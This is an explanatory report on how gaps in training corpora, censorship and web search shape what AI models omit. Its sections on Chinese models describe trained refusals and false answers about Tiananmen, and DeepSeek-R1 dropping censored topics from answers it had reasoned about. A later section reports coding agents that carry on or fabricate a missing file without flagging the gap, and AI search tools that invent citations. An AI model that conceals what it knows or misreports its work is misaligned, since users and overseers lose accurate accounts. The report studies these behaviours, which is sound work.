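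### A censored encyclopedia

An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), got closer to the missing text by comparing a censored source with a less censored one. It compared Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries, but none on the "June 4th Incident", the Chinese name for the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on such subjects, the site returned an error.

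Blocking a site also reduces what people write for it. Yang and Roberts cite research finding that after an earlier block of Wikipedia, in 2005, even contributors outside China wrote less, probably because they had lost many of their readers. An archive of deleted pages would not contain the articles they never wrote.

The study predates chatbots and used word embeddings, which represent how a corpus uses each word. Yang and Roberts took embeddings trained on each encyclopedia and calculated

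favourability of a word = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

Yang and Roberts found that words related to democracy had less favourable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, while words related to the Communist Party had more favourable ones. But their method compares word embeddings, and a word absent from a corpus has no embedding. They had to drop six of the words they had planned to compare because these were missing from one of the two vocabularies.

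The comparison also covered 18 dissidents and other people whom the party denounces. Baidu Baike was much more negative about them than Chinese Wikipedia when measured with words from party propaganda, such as synonyms of "chaos", but not when measured with a general list of positive and negative words. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike contained too little text about these people to give a clear result. Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller, but it had more pages linking to two-thirds of them than Baidu Baike did.

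They also used the embeddings to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was right 82.8 percent of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's, so a test of overall accuracy would not have revealed the censorship, which showed only in particular headlines. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, one program gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's leader, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

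Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. They concluded that it is hard to find out afterwards which views a corpus lacks.

### Three causes of the same silence

A chatbot may leave out an event because nobody wrote about it, because somebody removed the text, or because the developer trained the model to refuse the subject. The model may also be able to describe the event but omit it from an otherwise complete answer. Each cause should produce different results in tests.

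| Test | The text is missing | The model has learned to refuse | The model knows but leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus, if it is public | No text | Usually some text | Some text |
| Ask directly, many times | Guesses or "I don't know" | Refusals, with an occasional correct answer | Often a correct answer |
| Read the model's reasoning | No reliable details | Sometimes details, unless a filter blocks the question | Details that the answer lacks |

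The clearest evidence of trained refusal comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. If missing knowledge caused the refusals, they should have refused most often when the place was invented, because no corpus contains facts about it. The models also refused more often to help organise collective action than to help express an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government.

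In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 percent. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. But Chinese developers may also train on different text, and Liu and colleagues caution that comparing models by country of origin can't isolate one cause.

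A model that refuses a question may still have the answer. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Chinese models, which often refuse or give false answers about the Tiananmen protests, sometimes answer correctly. The information must therefore be in their weights. This test works because writers outside China have documented the protests thoroughly. A village protest that censors erased may have left no text in any language, and a model that refuses to discuss protests would refuse questions about it whether or not it had any information.

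In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They asked the model to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles censored in China. The model gave no reasoning and no answer for 12 topics. For another 72, it reasoned about the topic, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither result occurred for any of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

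Keywords repeated in the reasoning are weak evidence of knowledge, because the question already contained them. Qiu and colleagues therefore also had another DeepSeek model write the answer that the reasoning should have led to. Those answers referred to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation, which the real answers left out. This is better evidence that the first model had relevant content and omitted it. The study was possible because the archive records censored news, but the archive can't include a story that an editor never dared to run.

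The form of a refusal is also a clue to its cause. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) assume that an error message or the same stock reply to many different questions comes from a filter around the model, while refusals in varied wording come from its training. Filters can't fully explain DeepSeek-R1's censorship, which persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output, according to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

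Noels and colleagues found that in some apparent refusals, the model replied that it didn't know the person in the question. These replies could be honest. A model that has learned to admit ignorance instead of guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, will give more of them, and auditors could mistake them for censorship.

Missing text can also make a model avoid a subject without any instruction from its developer. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when questioned in Simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, but not in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use. A Western developer has no obvious reason to train a model to refuse in only one script, so censorship of the training text is the more likely cause.

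### When an omission becomes slant

An account that leaves out the facts favouring one side is both incomplete and slanted. Researchers can find such an omission by comparing accounts, as they could have done if three sources had described the Toreki flood.

| Fact | Government newspaper | Relief agency | Opposition website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people died | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6,000 people lost their homes | No | Yes | Yes |
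| Officials ignored a flood warning | No | No | Yes |
| Floodwater poisoned the wells | No | No | No |

Comparing the columns shows that the newspaper left out the displaced people and the warning. These omissions make the government look better, so they amount to slant. The poisoned wells are in the table only because the example is invented. A researcher with these three sources would have no reason to add that row.

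Noels and colleagues applied the same idea to models. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures and checked whether each description mentioned matters such as crimes or contributions to human rights. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 percent of the models with usable answers mentioned. Most models' answers attributed a crime to 310 figures from developed countries other than the United States, and GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9 percent of them.

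This method can't find a gap that most models share. Among the 57 figures born in China, the models agreed on a crime for only nine, which leaves little to compare. Most of the models were Western, so the standard leans towards what Western models report, and the method may overstate omissions by the others. Shorter answers also tend to omit more, possibly for reasons unrelated to politics.

The *ElephantBench* results showed that models often leave out the less repeated of two documented accounts, so an omission doesn't always come from a gap in the corpus or a political choice. Comparing answers can reveal that an account is missing, but finding out why requires examining the corpus, repeating questions or reading the model's reasoning.

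Comparisons between languages have a similar limit. Waight and colleagues' method works for China partly because people have written so much about Chinese politics in English. If foreign journalists ignore a country and its own press is not allowed to criticise the government, a model will have little criticism to draw on in either language. Its answers in the two languages would then be equally favourable, and the test would find no slant.

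## How can missing information be detected?

Detecting an omission requires something to compare the corpus or the model with, such as a register of events, an article in another language, or the uncut version of a shortened text. If that source lacks the same information, the omission goes undetected.

### Checking a corpus against a register

The most direct method is to search the corpus for each event in an event register and count those that have no document. The searches are fast with an index like Infini-gram, which *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used to count phrases across 4 trillion tokens in milliseconds.

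Suppose a register lists 200 floods over ten years in the region around Toreki. A researcher searches an open corpus for each flooded district's name within 100 words of "flood", reads the matches, and repeats the search with other spellings and in the local languages.

| Step | Floods with a document | Floods without one |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the district's name near "flood" | 140 | 60 |
| Discard matches about another place or another flood | 110 | 90 |
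| Add floods that appear under another spelling or in another language | 125 | 75 |

The first search suggests that the corpus lacks 30 percent of the floods, but the corrected figure is 37.5 percent, or 75 floods. A large news archive can help show why they are missing. If the archive has articles about 30 of them, the press covered those floods but the articles never reached the corpus. The press probably never covered the other 45, though the archive may be incomplete too.

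Names cause many of the errors. *LMEnt* compared ways of finding every passage in a copy of Wikipedia that mentions a given entity. When the search used the entity's names, as few as 27 percent of the results were about the right entity. "Buffalo" can mean a city or a football team, and some passages refer to the team only as "the team". The paper's own index, which links each mention to an identifier for the entity, kept precision above 97 percent. Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight powerful chips. FineWeb is more than 4,000 times as large, so the same chips would need about 57 years, although a developer with 8,000 of them could finish in three weeks. Having a language model read only the passages that pass a keyword filter, as Cai and colleagues did with news articles, would take much less computing.

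The closest published example of a register check uses news articles instead of a pretraining corpus. *The Course of News Events* (2026) compares 2,014 entries in the EM-DAT disaster register with 4,567 news events. The news events are apparently the German landslide reports that Madureira and colleagues collected, since both sets number 4,567. Of the EM-DAT entries, 57.7 percent had no relevant news near the date the disaster began.

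That percentage depends on the matching rule. Searching the news for each entry produced 851 matches, but 89 of them fell partway through a run of news. Excluding those 89 raises the share of entries with no news to 62 percent. A matching date also doesn't prove that the news was about the same disaster, because 60 news events matched more than one entry.

The register has gaps of its own, especially if its compilers rely on the press. According to *LEMONADE* (2025), the roughly 200 specialists who compile ACLED use news media and reports from international organisations, charities, security agencies, local partners and social media. An entry from a local partner can reveal an event that the press missed, so researchers could run the check on those entries separately. Mistakes in a register can also create false gaps, because a search for the wrong town would probably find nothing. ACLED's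 staff found inaccurate locations in 12 of 1,265 events they reviewed, an error rate of about 1 percent, which hardly matters when a third of the events are missing.

No published study appears to have checked a pretraining corpus against a whole register. Chen and colleagues counted how often a corpus mentioned 43 disasters, but all of them were well known.

### Auditing a corpus by region and topic

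Researchers can also look for gaps without a list of events, by sorting a corpus by place and subject and checking which categories have little or no text. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion.

Researchers assigned each document to a country using only its web address. Their program first looks for an explicit country setting in the address, then checks a table of 1.3 million address patterns that the researchers had linked to countries using data from Common Crawl. If both fail, it looks for clues such as "/uk/" in the address or an ending such as ".de". The program found a country for 25.6 percent of the documents, leaving 23 billion without one.

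Even the labels it did assign are imprecise. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that a sample of their most confident labels matched the location of the website's server 22 percent of the time and the country declared in the page's code 41 percent of the time. These two signals measure different things, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. A label also describes the website, not the subject of the page. If the relief agency's website has an address ending in ".org", its table on Toreki might get no label at all, or the label of the country where the agency has its headquarters.

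Al Ghussin and colleagues then sorted the text into 14 cultural topics, including norms, dialects and artefacts. Combining these with 19 world regions gave 266 cells, all of which had the 50 or more documents needed to count as covered. Gaps appeared only when they replaced the regions with language-country pairs. At that level, 7.7 percent of the cells had too little text in the corpus and no test in any of the 277 cultural benchmarks they examined. Chichewa in Malawi, with 546 documents, fell short on all 14 topics.

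An earlier version of the audit had found blind spots covering whole regions, including the entire Caribbean, because the researchers had sampled only about one-fiftieth of the English text. When they switched to the full corpus, English documents from the Caribbean rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million, and the regional gaps closed. A topic with 1,000 documents would have only about 20 in such a sample and would fail the 50-document test, so audits of samples are most likely to produce false gaps where coverage is thin.

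The topic labels are also uncertain. Two people who labelled the same 100 topics agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and the program's final label matched their consensus 22.4 percent of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly reassigned labels at the error rate they had measured, and all 266 regional cells stayed covered in all 1,000 trials. The 7.7 percent figure is less robust, rising to 37.6 percent if each topic counts only towards its best label instead of being spread over several.

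Document counts can also overstate how many people wrote the text. In a third of the language-country pairs, more than half of the documents came from one website. In 83 pairs, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

This kind of audit is mainly useful for choosing where to look for missing events. Its "Middle Africa" region has 20.5 million English documents, easily enough to count as covered, but possibly none of them mentions a particular flood.

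### Comparing languages and sources

Comparing two sources on the same subject can show what each leaves out. *WikiGap* (2025) does this with Wikipedia, using a language-model-based program called InfoGap. The program compares articles on one subject in two languages and separates the facts found in both from those found in only one. For example, both articles on oolong may state that it is a semi-oxidised Chinese tea, while only the English one mentions that American restaurants serve it.

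Researchers could compare English and Hausa news reports of a flood in the same way. Someone would then have to judge which differences matter, since readers of other editions lose little by not hearing about American restaurants. The simplest and probably most useful finding would be an event reported in only one of the two languages.

The comparison can fail if the model doing the matching handles one language poorly. It may then overlook a fact in the Hausa article and list it as missing. Articles that are translations of each other also share their omissions. But the overlap between two sources gives a clue to how much both missed.

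### Estimating what no list contains

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating how many things are missing from every list. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. Human rights researchers use lists of victims in place of catches to estimate unrecorded deaths in war. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, for example, estimated in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, nearly three times the number reported to it.

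With two lists, the formula is

estimated total = (events in list A × events in list B) / events in both lists

Suppose the register of 200 floods is list A, and list B contains 120 floods that satellites detected in the same region and years. The lists share 80 floods, so the register contains two-thirds of the floods that the satellites detected. If it also contains two-thirds of all floods, the total is 300. Together the lists name 240 different floods, so about 60 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the 95 percent range for the total is roughly 270 to 330.

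The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. If this assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong.

| Relationship between the lists | Floods on both | Estimated total | Estimated floods on neither | Actual floods on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Compilers rely on the same news agency | 110 | 218 | 8 | 90 |
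| Compilers mostly cover different areas | 50 | 480 | 210 | 30 |

For gaps in the news, the problem in the second row is the most likely. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) measured how well Wikipedia covers floods by comparing it with three lists of floods. Staff at one list, Floodlist, record news and information about the latest floods, and another list, EM-DAT, includes press agencies among its sources. If both lists use the same agency reports, they will overlap too much, and an estimate of unrecorded floods based on that overlap will be too low.

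Independent sources don't fully solve this, because satellites and relief workers both tend to record the largest floods, which also inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another, but they still have to assume that a similar pattern holds for events missing from every list. Mistakes in matching records can raise the estimate instead. If the researcher failed to recognise 10 of the 80 shared floods because the two lists spelled the districts differently, the estimated total would rise from 300 to 343.

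Like the estimate based on facts seen only once, capture-recapture can't count events that had no chance of being recorded. A flood too small for satellites to detect, in a place where no agency works, is left out of the total.

### Asking the model

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can usually only question the model. They can repeat a question and see whether the answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did, or measure the probability the model assigns to each word.

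A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers about rare facts are correct. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, with little uncertainty, but was highly uncertain about "II", a token that was already in the question. Two systems that look things up when the model is uncertain did almost no better than the model alone on questions about entities that appeared in the corpus ten times or fewer.

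A model may also not mention that information is missing. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), researchers deleted a fact that a programming task required and recorded what coding agents did. The agents said they were blocked in 17 of 46 trials, carried on in 26, and created the missing file in three. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. The agents that carried on may have noticed the gap, but a user could not tell whether they had.

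Min and colleagues' system, QuCo-RAG, uses counts from a pretraining corpus instead of the model's confidence. Before the model answers, a program counts how often the people, places and things in the question appear in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, the system looks up documents first. It then checks each sentence that the model writes. A small model extracts the claims as triplets, such as a film, "directed by" and a name, and the program counts

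co-occurrence = number of 1,000-token passages that contain both the film and the name

If the count is zero for any claim, the system looks up documents and rewrites the sentence. A zero count means the corpus contains no direct evidence for the claim. A higher count doesn't show that the claim is true, because two names can appear together for many reasons.

Min and colleagues tested QuCo-RAG on questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, answered 28.5 percent correctly without lookups, 29.7 percent with the best competing method and 41.7 percent with QuCo-RAG. The counts came from OLMo-2's own training data, but they also helped models whose training data is secret, presumably because large web corpora overlap so much. GPT-5's chat version, for example, rose from 50.1 to 59.7 percent.

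The system would probably miss many gaps about events. Suppose a user asks how many people died in the Toreki flood and names the country. If "Toreki" appears three times in the corpus and the country two million times, their average count is about a million, which is too high for the first check to trigger a lookup. The second check compares names, and Min and colleagues leave numerical claims and events to future work, so an invented death toll could pass. Their matching also treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different places. Finally, a corpus from 2024 can't provide useful counts for events in 2025.

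### Noticing that something is absent

Some tests measure whether a model notices that something is missing from a text. In the best known, *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tested found them almost perfectly.

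Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, has no token to attend to where a line was deleted. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. That supports the explanation but isn't a practical fix, since only someone who already knows where the gaps are can mark them.

The best scores varied widely with the kind of text, from 96.0 on number sequences to 87.3 on poems and 40.0 on code changes. GPT-4.1 mini also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences, so a single omission may be the hardest to find. All 14 models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

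Noticing an absence is harder without the original for comparison. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses 452 pictures of objects with an essential part missing. Nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, noticed the absence in 40 to 70 percent of the pictures, while people noticed it in 98 percent. The models were right about at least 94 percent of the unedited pictures, so trouble processing images in general doesn't explain the result. They probably fill in what such objects normally have, much as a model fills in a plausible death toll.

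Models that check other models' work are also worse at detecting omissions than errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It beat chance by 28 percentage points at detecting wrongly included items but by only 4 points at detecting missing ones, a margin too small to distinguish from zero. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on flawed reasoning about pictures. They identified every contradiction but only 28.4 percent of the omissions.

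Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges could detect missing facts when given the source. They removed single facts from medical notes and gave the judges the transcript of each consultation. The judges scored the flawed note below the complete one 50 to 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. For added or altered facts, the range was 79 to 94 percent. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not raise detection of missing facts to a usable level.

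The judge did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The best version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, so it still missed most of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes. The method works on the same principle as a register check. A question like "Does the note mention the patient's allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. Events in the world have no transcript, so somebody has to supply the list of facts.

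### Why standard benchmarks miss these gaps

Benchmark makers usually take the correct answers to their questions from published sources, so a fact that nobody wrote down can't become a question. Suppose 100 floods happened, the press covered 20, and a model can describe 19 of those but none of the rest. The model would score 95 percent on a benchmark based on news articles, although it can describe only 19 percent of the floods.

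SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that OpenAI released in 2024, shows the problem. OpenAI favoured questions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o struggled to answer, but each of the 4,326 questions needs a single, indisputable answer that a written source can confirm. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that encyclopedias such as Wikipedia and Britannica were the main source for 72.8 percent of the questions. About 99 percent of all source links led to English-language pages.

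They also found 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4 percent of the total. Of these, 128 concern Colombia, and one contributor wrote 117 of them, all asking when a Colombian municipality was founded. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4 percent. A model could gain almost 3 points on SimpleQA by memorising a table of founding dates, and the score would not show that it had learned nothing else about Colombia.

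Zahra and colleagues also scored each question for cultural narrowness, but independent raters disagreed widely on several parts of the scale, so the counts are more reliable than the scores.

Many countries have few datasets of any kind. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,462 records of datasets from research papers on language technology and looked for the countries each one represents. It found no datasets for 39 of 197 countries. Across all pairings of a country with one of 30 types of task, such as translation, 79.2 percent had no dataset. These figures overstate the gap, because only 18.2 percent of the records clearly identify a country. A pairing may be empty only because researchers did not record where a dataset's text came from. The collection includes training data as well as tests, and leaves out datasets that appeared only on company or government websites.

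Al Ghussin and colleagues found a related gap in cultural benchmarks. For 56 of the 266 pairs of region and topic they examined, the corpus had text but no benchmark tested the topic for that region. The Caribbean lacked a benchmark for 11 of the 14 topics, and Central America for 10. The benchmarks therefore can't show how much models know about these subjects.

*WorldBench* and *NaijaFacts* partly avoid the problem because their questions come from official statistics, which exist for many places that journalists rarely visit. A benchmark for events could similarly start from a register and ask one question about every entry, even if no article covers it. It should also penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, so that guessing doesn't improve a model's score.

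## Does web search supply what the training data lacks?

Web search can supply missing information only if somebody has published it and the search finds it. It works well for widely reported events that happened after a model's training ended. When a subject has little coverage, the system can lose the right page at any step between the question and the answer, and the remaining pages may be unreliable or false.

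### How a search-backed answer comes together

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people died in the Toreki flood, and the relief agency's table is still online. To find it, the chatbot has to run a search. Some systems search for every question, and others let the model decide. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested two of each kind. A model that skips the search may invent a death toll, even though the table has the correct one.

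Next, the model writes the search queries, and it can split a long question into several. If it writes them in English and the agency's table is in the local language, or if the table spells the district differently, the table may not match any of them.

The search engine then ranks the pages in its index, which is its stored copy of the web. Most language models have no index of their own and receive ranked lists from a search engine. A page the engine never indexed can't appear on the list. Research that Kerche and colleagues cited found that results over many queries converge on a small set of high-traffic sites. The agency's table could easily rank fortieth, behind articles about Halvern.

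The system selects pages from the search results for the model to read. It may reorder the results, for example to favour sites that its developer trusts. A table with no explanatory text on a rarely visited site is less likely to be selected.

Finally, the model combines what it has read into an answer. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways the answer may treat a page: use its content without a link, cite it with a link, list the link without using the content, or leave the page out. With few pages to draw on, the model may also merge two events and report the toll of a neighbouring district's flood as Toreki's.

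Users see only the final answer, and companies publish little about the other steps. This may change in Europe, where the EU designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under its Digital Services Act in August 2026. According to Kerche and colleagues, OpenAI must now assess the risks in how ChatGPT retrieves and selects sources, and approved researchers can request data on them.

### News from nine Latin American countries

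Kerche and colleagues compared the news sources that people get from search engines with those they get from language models that search the web. They took events from GDELT, a news-monitoring database, for 29 April to 29 May 2025. As far as the developers had disclosed, the models' training data ended before then, so the models would need to search. For each of nine countries (Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti), the researchers selected the 200 events with the most mentions in the news and the 200 with the fewest, ignoring any with fewer than five. After removing events with no proper connection to the country, they had 1,901.

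GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question someone might type and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or French. The researchers then sent the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models, posing as four kinds of user.

| User | Location | Language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Country of the event | Local language |
| Tourist | Country of the event | English |
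| Diaspora | United States | Local language |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

This produced 49,207 requests. For search engines, the researchers kept the first ten results, because people rarely look further. They then picked out the news sites and assigned each to a country, mainly by its web address, its registration record or a manual check.

For local users, 41.3 percent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. Every language model returned a smaller share. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the average search engine.

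| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

The differences for diaspora users with GPT-4o mini and for tourists and foreigners with Claude could be due to chance. The only consistent pattern is that local users got less domestic news from the models than from search engines. If an answer drew on ten news outlets, about four would be domestic with an average search engine and about three with Perplexity. Users in the other groups sometimes got more domestic news from a model, particularly from GPT-4o mini.

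The loss also depends on which search engine a person would otherwise use. Google returned the smallest domestic share of the three engines, and GPT-4o mini's share for local users was not significantly lower than Google's. In Peru, the gap between Google and the other two engines was more than 20 points, larger than the average loss from switching to any of the models.

Only Brazil and Argentina had a domestic share above 50 percent in every system. The share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, such as .br for Brazil. This fits the earlier stages of the chain, since a search engine can find little domestic reporting if a country has few news sites online.

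### How many outlets does a system really use?

A system could return plenty of domestic news and still rely on the same two newspapers every time. To measure this, Kerche and colleagues compared the outlets in every pair of answers:

overlap of two answers = outlets in both / (outlets in the first × outlets in the second)

effective number of outlets = 1 / average overlap

The overlap between two answers is the chance that an outlet picked at random from one is the same as an outlet picked at random from the other. Suppose a system answers three questions, using a national daily and a news agency for each of the first two, and the same daily and a provincial paper for the third. The first two answers share both outlets, so their overlap is 2 / (2 × 2), or 0.5. The third shares one outlet with each of the others, so each of those overlaps is 0.25. The average overlap is one third, so the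 effective number of outlets is 3. If the third answer had used the news agency instead of the provincial paper, every overlap would be 0.5 and the effective number would fall to 2.

An effective number of 100 means that a system's answers overlap as much as if it had drawn evenly on 100 outlets. Three answers give only a rough estimate, but Kerche and colleagues had between 108 and 305 events for each country.

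| System | Local user, within a country | Foreigner, within a country | Foreigner, across all nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | 124.0 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | 132.5 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | 127.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 67.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | 118.1 |

For questions in English about one country, every model drew on a narrower range of news outlets than every search engine. Local users had less variety to lose, because the search engines already gave them about half as many effective outlets as they gave foreign users. A local user who switched from Google to Grok would get a wider range of outlets, but a smaller share of them would be domestic.

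GPT-4o mini's answers to foreigners overlapped as much as if it had used about 14 outlets for all nine countries. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o mini, because the researchers could see only the sources it cited, but could see everything the other systems retrieved. Claude's results for local users cover fewer countries because its web search was available in only five of the nine.

### What the Latin American study can show about omission

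Kerche and colleagues counted sources and did not grade the answers, so a smaller share of domestic news doesn't prove that any information was missing. Foreign outlets may be the best sources for some questions. The paper's example of a full answer is about who had campaigned for the release of an American veteran detained in Venezuela, according to the veteran's family. Grok's first six sources were five American outlets and an Indian one, which seems reasonable for a story about an American family. A similar mix would be worse for a dispute over a mine, where a provincial paper might be the only outlet that had spoken to the residents.

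The 41.3 percent figure is also less reliable than the differences between systems. Some of the paper's sample questions barely concern the country they are assigned to. One Brazilian question is about the release of a hostage held by Hamas, and one Mexican question is about a weekend festival in the American Midwest. Questions like these lower the domestic share for every system. The local user in Haiti asks in French, although many Haitians speak only Haitian Creole, so the study probably understates how hard it is for them to find local news.

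All four models were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026, and newer ones may choose sources differently. Companies can also change how their products search without changing the model, so search could soon perform better or worse than the study found.

The more basic limit is that every event in the test had at least five mentions in a news database, which excluded any event that no outlet reported. The researchers included both the most and the least mentioned events above that threshold, but the results don't separate the two groups. The study therefore tests how well search finds journalism that exists, and even a perfect score on both measures would provide no information about a Latin American Toreki, if there is one.

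### Does searching make the answers better?

Giving a small model the right document more than doubled its accuracy in tests by Gu and colleagues. A real search often finds a less suitable one. Kerche and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2025 that measured the effect of real searches.

Lertvittayakumjorn and others tested the cultural knowledge of models without web access, Google's Gemini using Google Search, and models that could consult a purpose-built collection of cultural facts. Search made Gemini's answers slightly more accurate, while the purpose-built collection had mixed effects. Search also made stereotyped answers more likely in tests designed to catch them, and did not improve the cultural detail in open-ended stories. This may be because outsiders write many of the web pages about little-known cultures, so a search returns the outsiders' view.

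The second experiment, *XRAG*, tested models on questions about recent news that they could answer only by reading the supplied documents, which were in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The models answered 61.6 percent correctly when the researchers first translated the documents into English, and 57.6 percent when they did not. A four-point loss is tolerable, but these five languages are among those with the most text online. The loss would probably be larger in Yoruba or Hausa, since the models tested by Afolabi and colleagues did much worse on questions in Nigerian languages than on the same questions in English.

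More information doesn't always help, since the event counts lowered two models' scores at forecasting wars. A search tool also doesn't stop a model from guessing. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which asked eight older AI search tools to find and cite news articles. The tools rarely declined questions they couldn't answer accurately, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools made up links or cited reprints and copies instead of the original article. A reprint usually contains the same facts, so citing one matters more to the original publisher, which loses a visit, than to the reader.

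### Councils and police instead of reporters

A British test shows which sources chatbots use when people ask about their own town. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports research by Searchable, a firm that specialises in making clients visible in AI answers and so stands to gain if publishers worry about being left out. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two AI features of Google's search engine 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads and council decisions. It used 30,000 prompts in total, which implies that each assistant answered every question three times.

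ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3 percent of questions and local news for 0.9 percent. Elsewhere in the results, local papers account for 21.2 percent of its citations and national papers for 18.8 percent. Both pairs of figures can be right only if they cover different questions, and the first pair probably covers council business. Wales Online was the only local title among the 20 news sources ChatGPT cited most often on local questions, and it ranked 18th. On crime, police websites appeared in 95.9 percent of answers and supplied 57.8 percent of the sources.

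For some questions, an official page is a better source than a newspaper. A newspaper that reports a road closure, for example, has usually copied the date from the council. Official pages also exist in towns that have lost their newspaper, so search can answer questions there that a model could never answer from its weights, particularly about details that change every week.

A council or a police force decides what to publish about itself. Suppose officials in Halvern received a flood warning and ignored it. The council's website would list the closed roads, the shelters and the official death toll, and a chatbot that relied on it would give a correct and well-sourced answer. That answer would leave out the warning, because only a reporter or an inquiry would have produced a document about it. Readers could not detect the omission by checking the sources, since all of them would be authentic.

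Searchable's test counted citations, so it can't show how often this happens. A high share for councils could mean that chatbots overlook local reporting or that there was none to cite, and the second is likely in at least some of the 100 towns. To find out, someone would have to check, for each question, whether a local paper had reported something that the official page left out.

National sources can also crowd out local ones. Finn, Bell and colleagues, in *Why we should be wary of what GenAI tells us*, found that generative AI skews its answers about American elections towards the national level and can invent answers to questions that need more nuance. A voter who asks about a county race may therefore get an answer mostly about Congress.

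If chatbots send fewer readers to local outlets, the outlets may lose subscriptions and advertising, as Kerche and colleagues point out. Some would then publish less, leaving less for later searches to find. None of these studies has measured this feedback loop.

### When a search finds only what one person wrote

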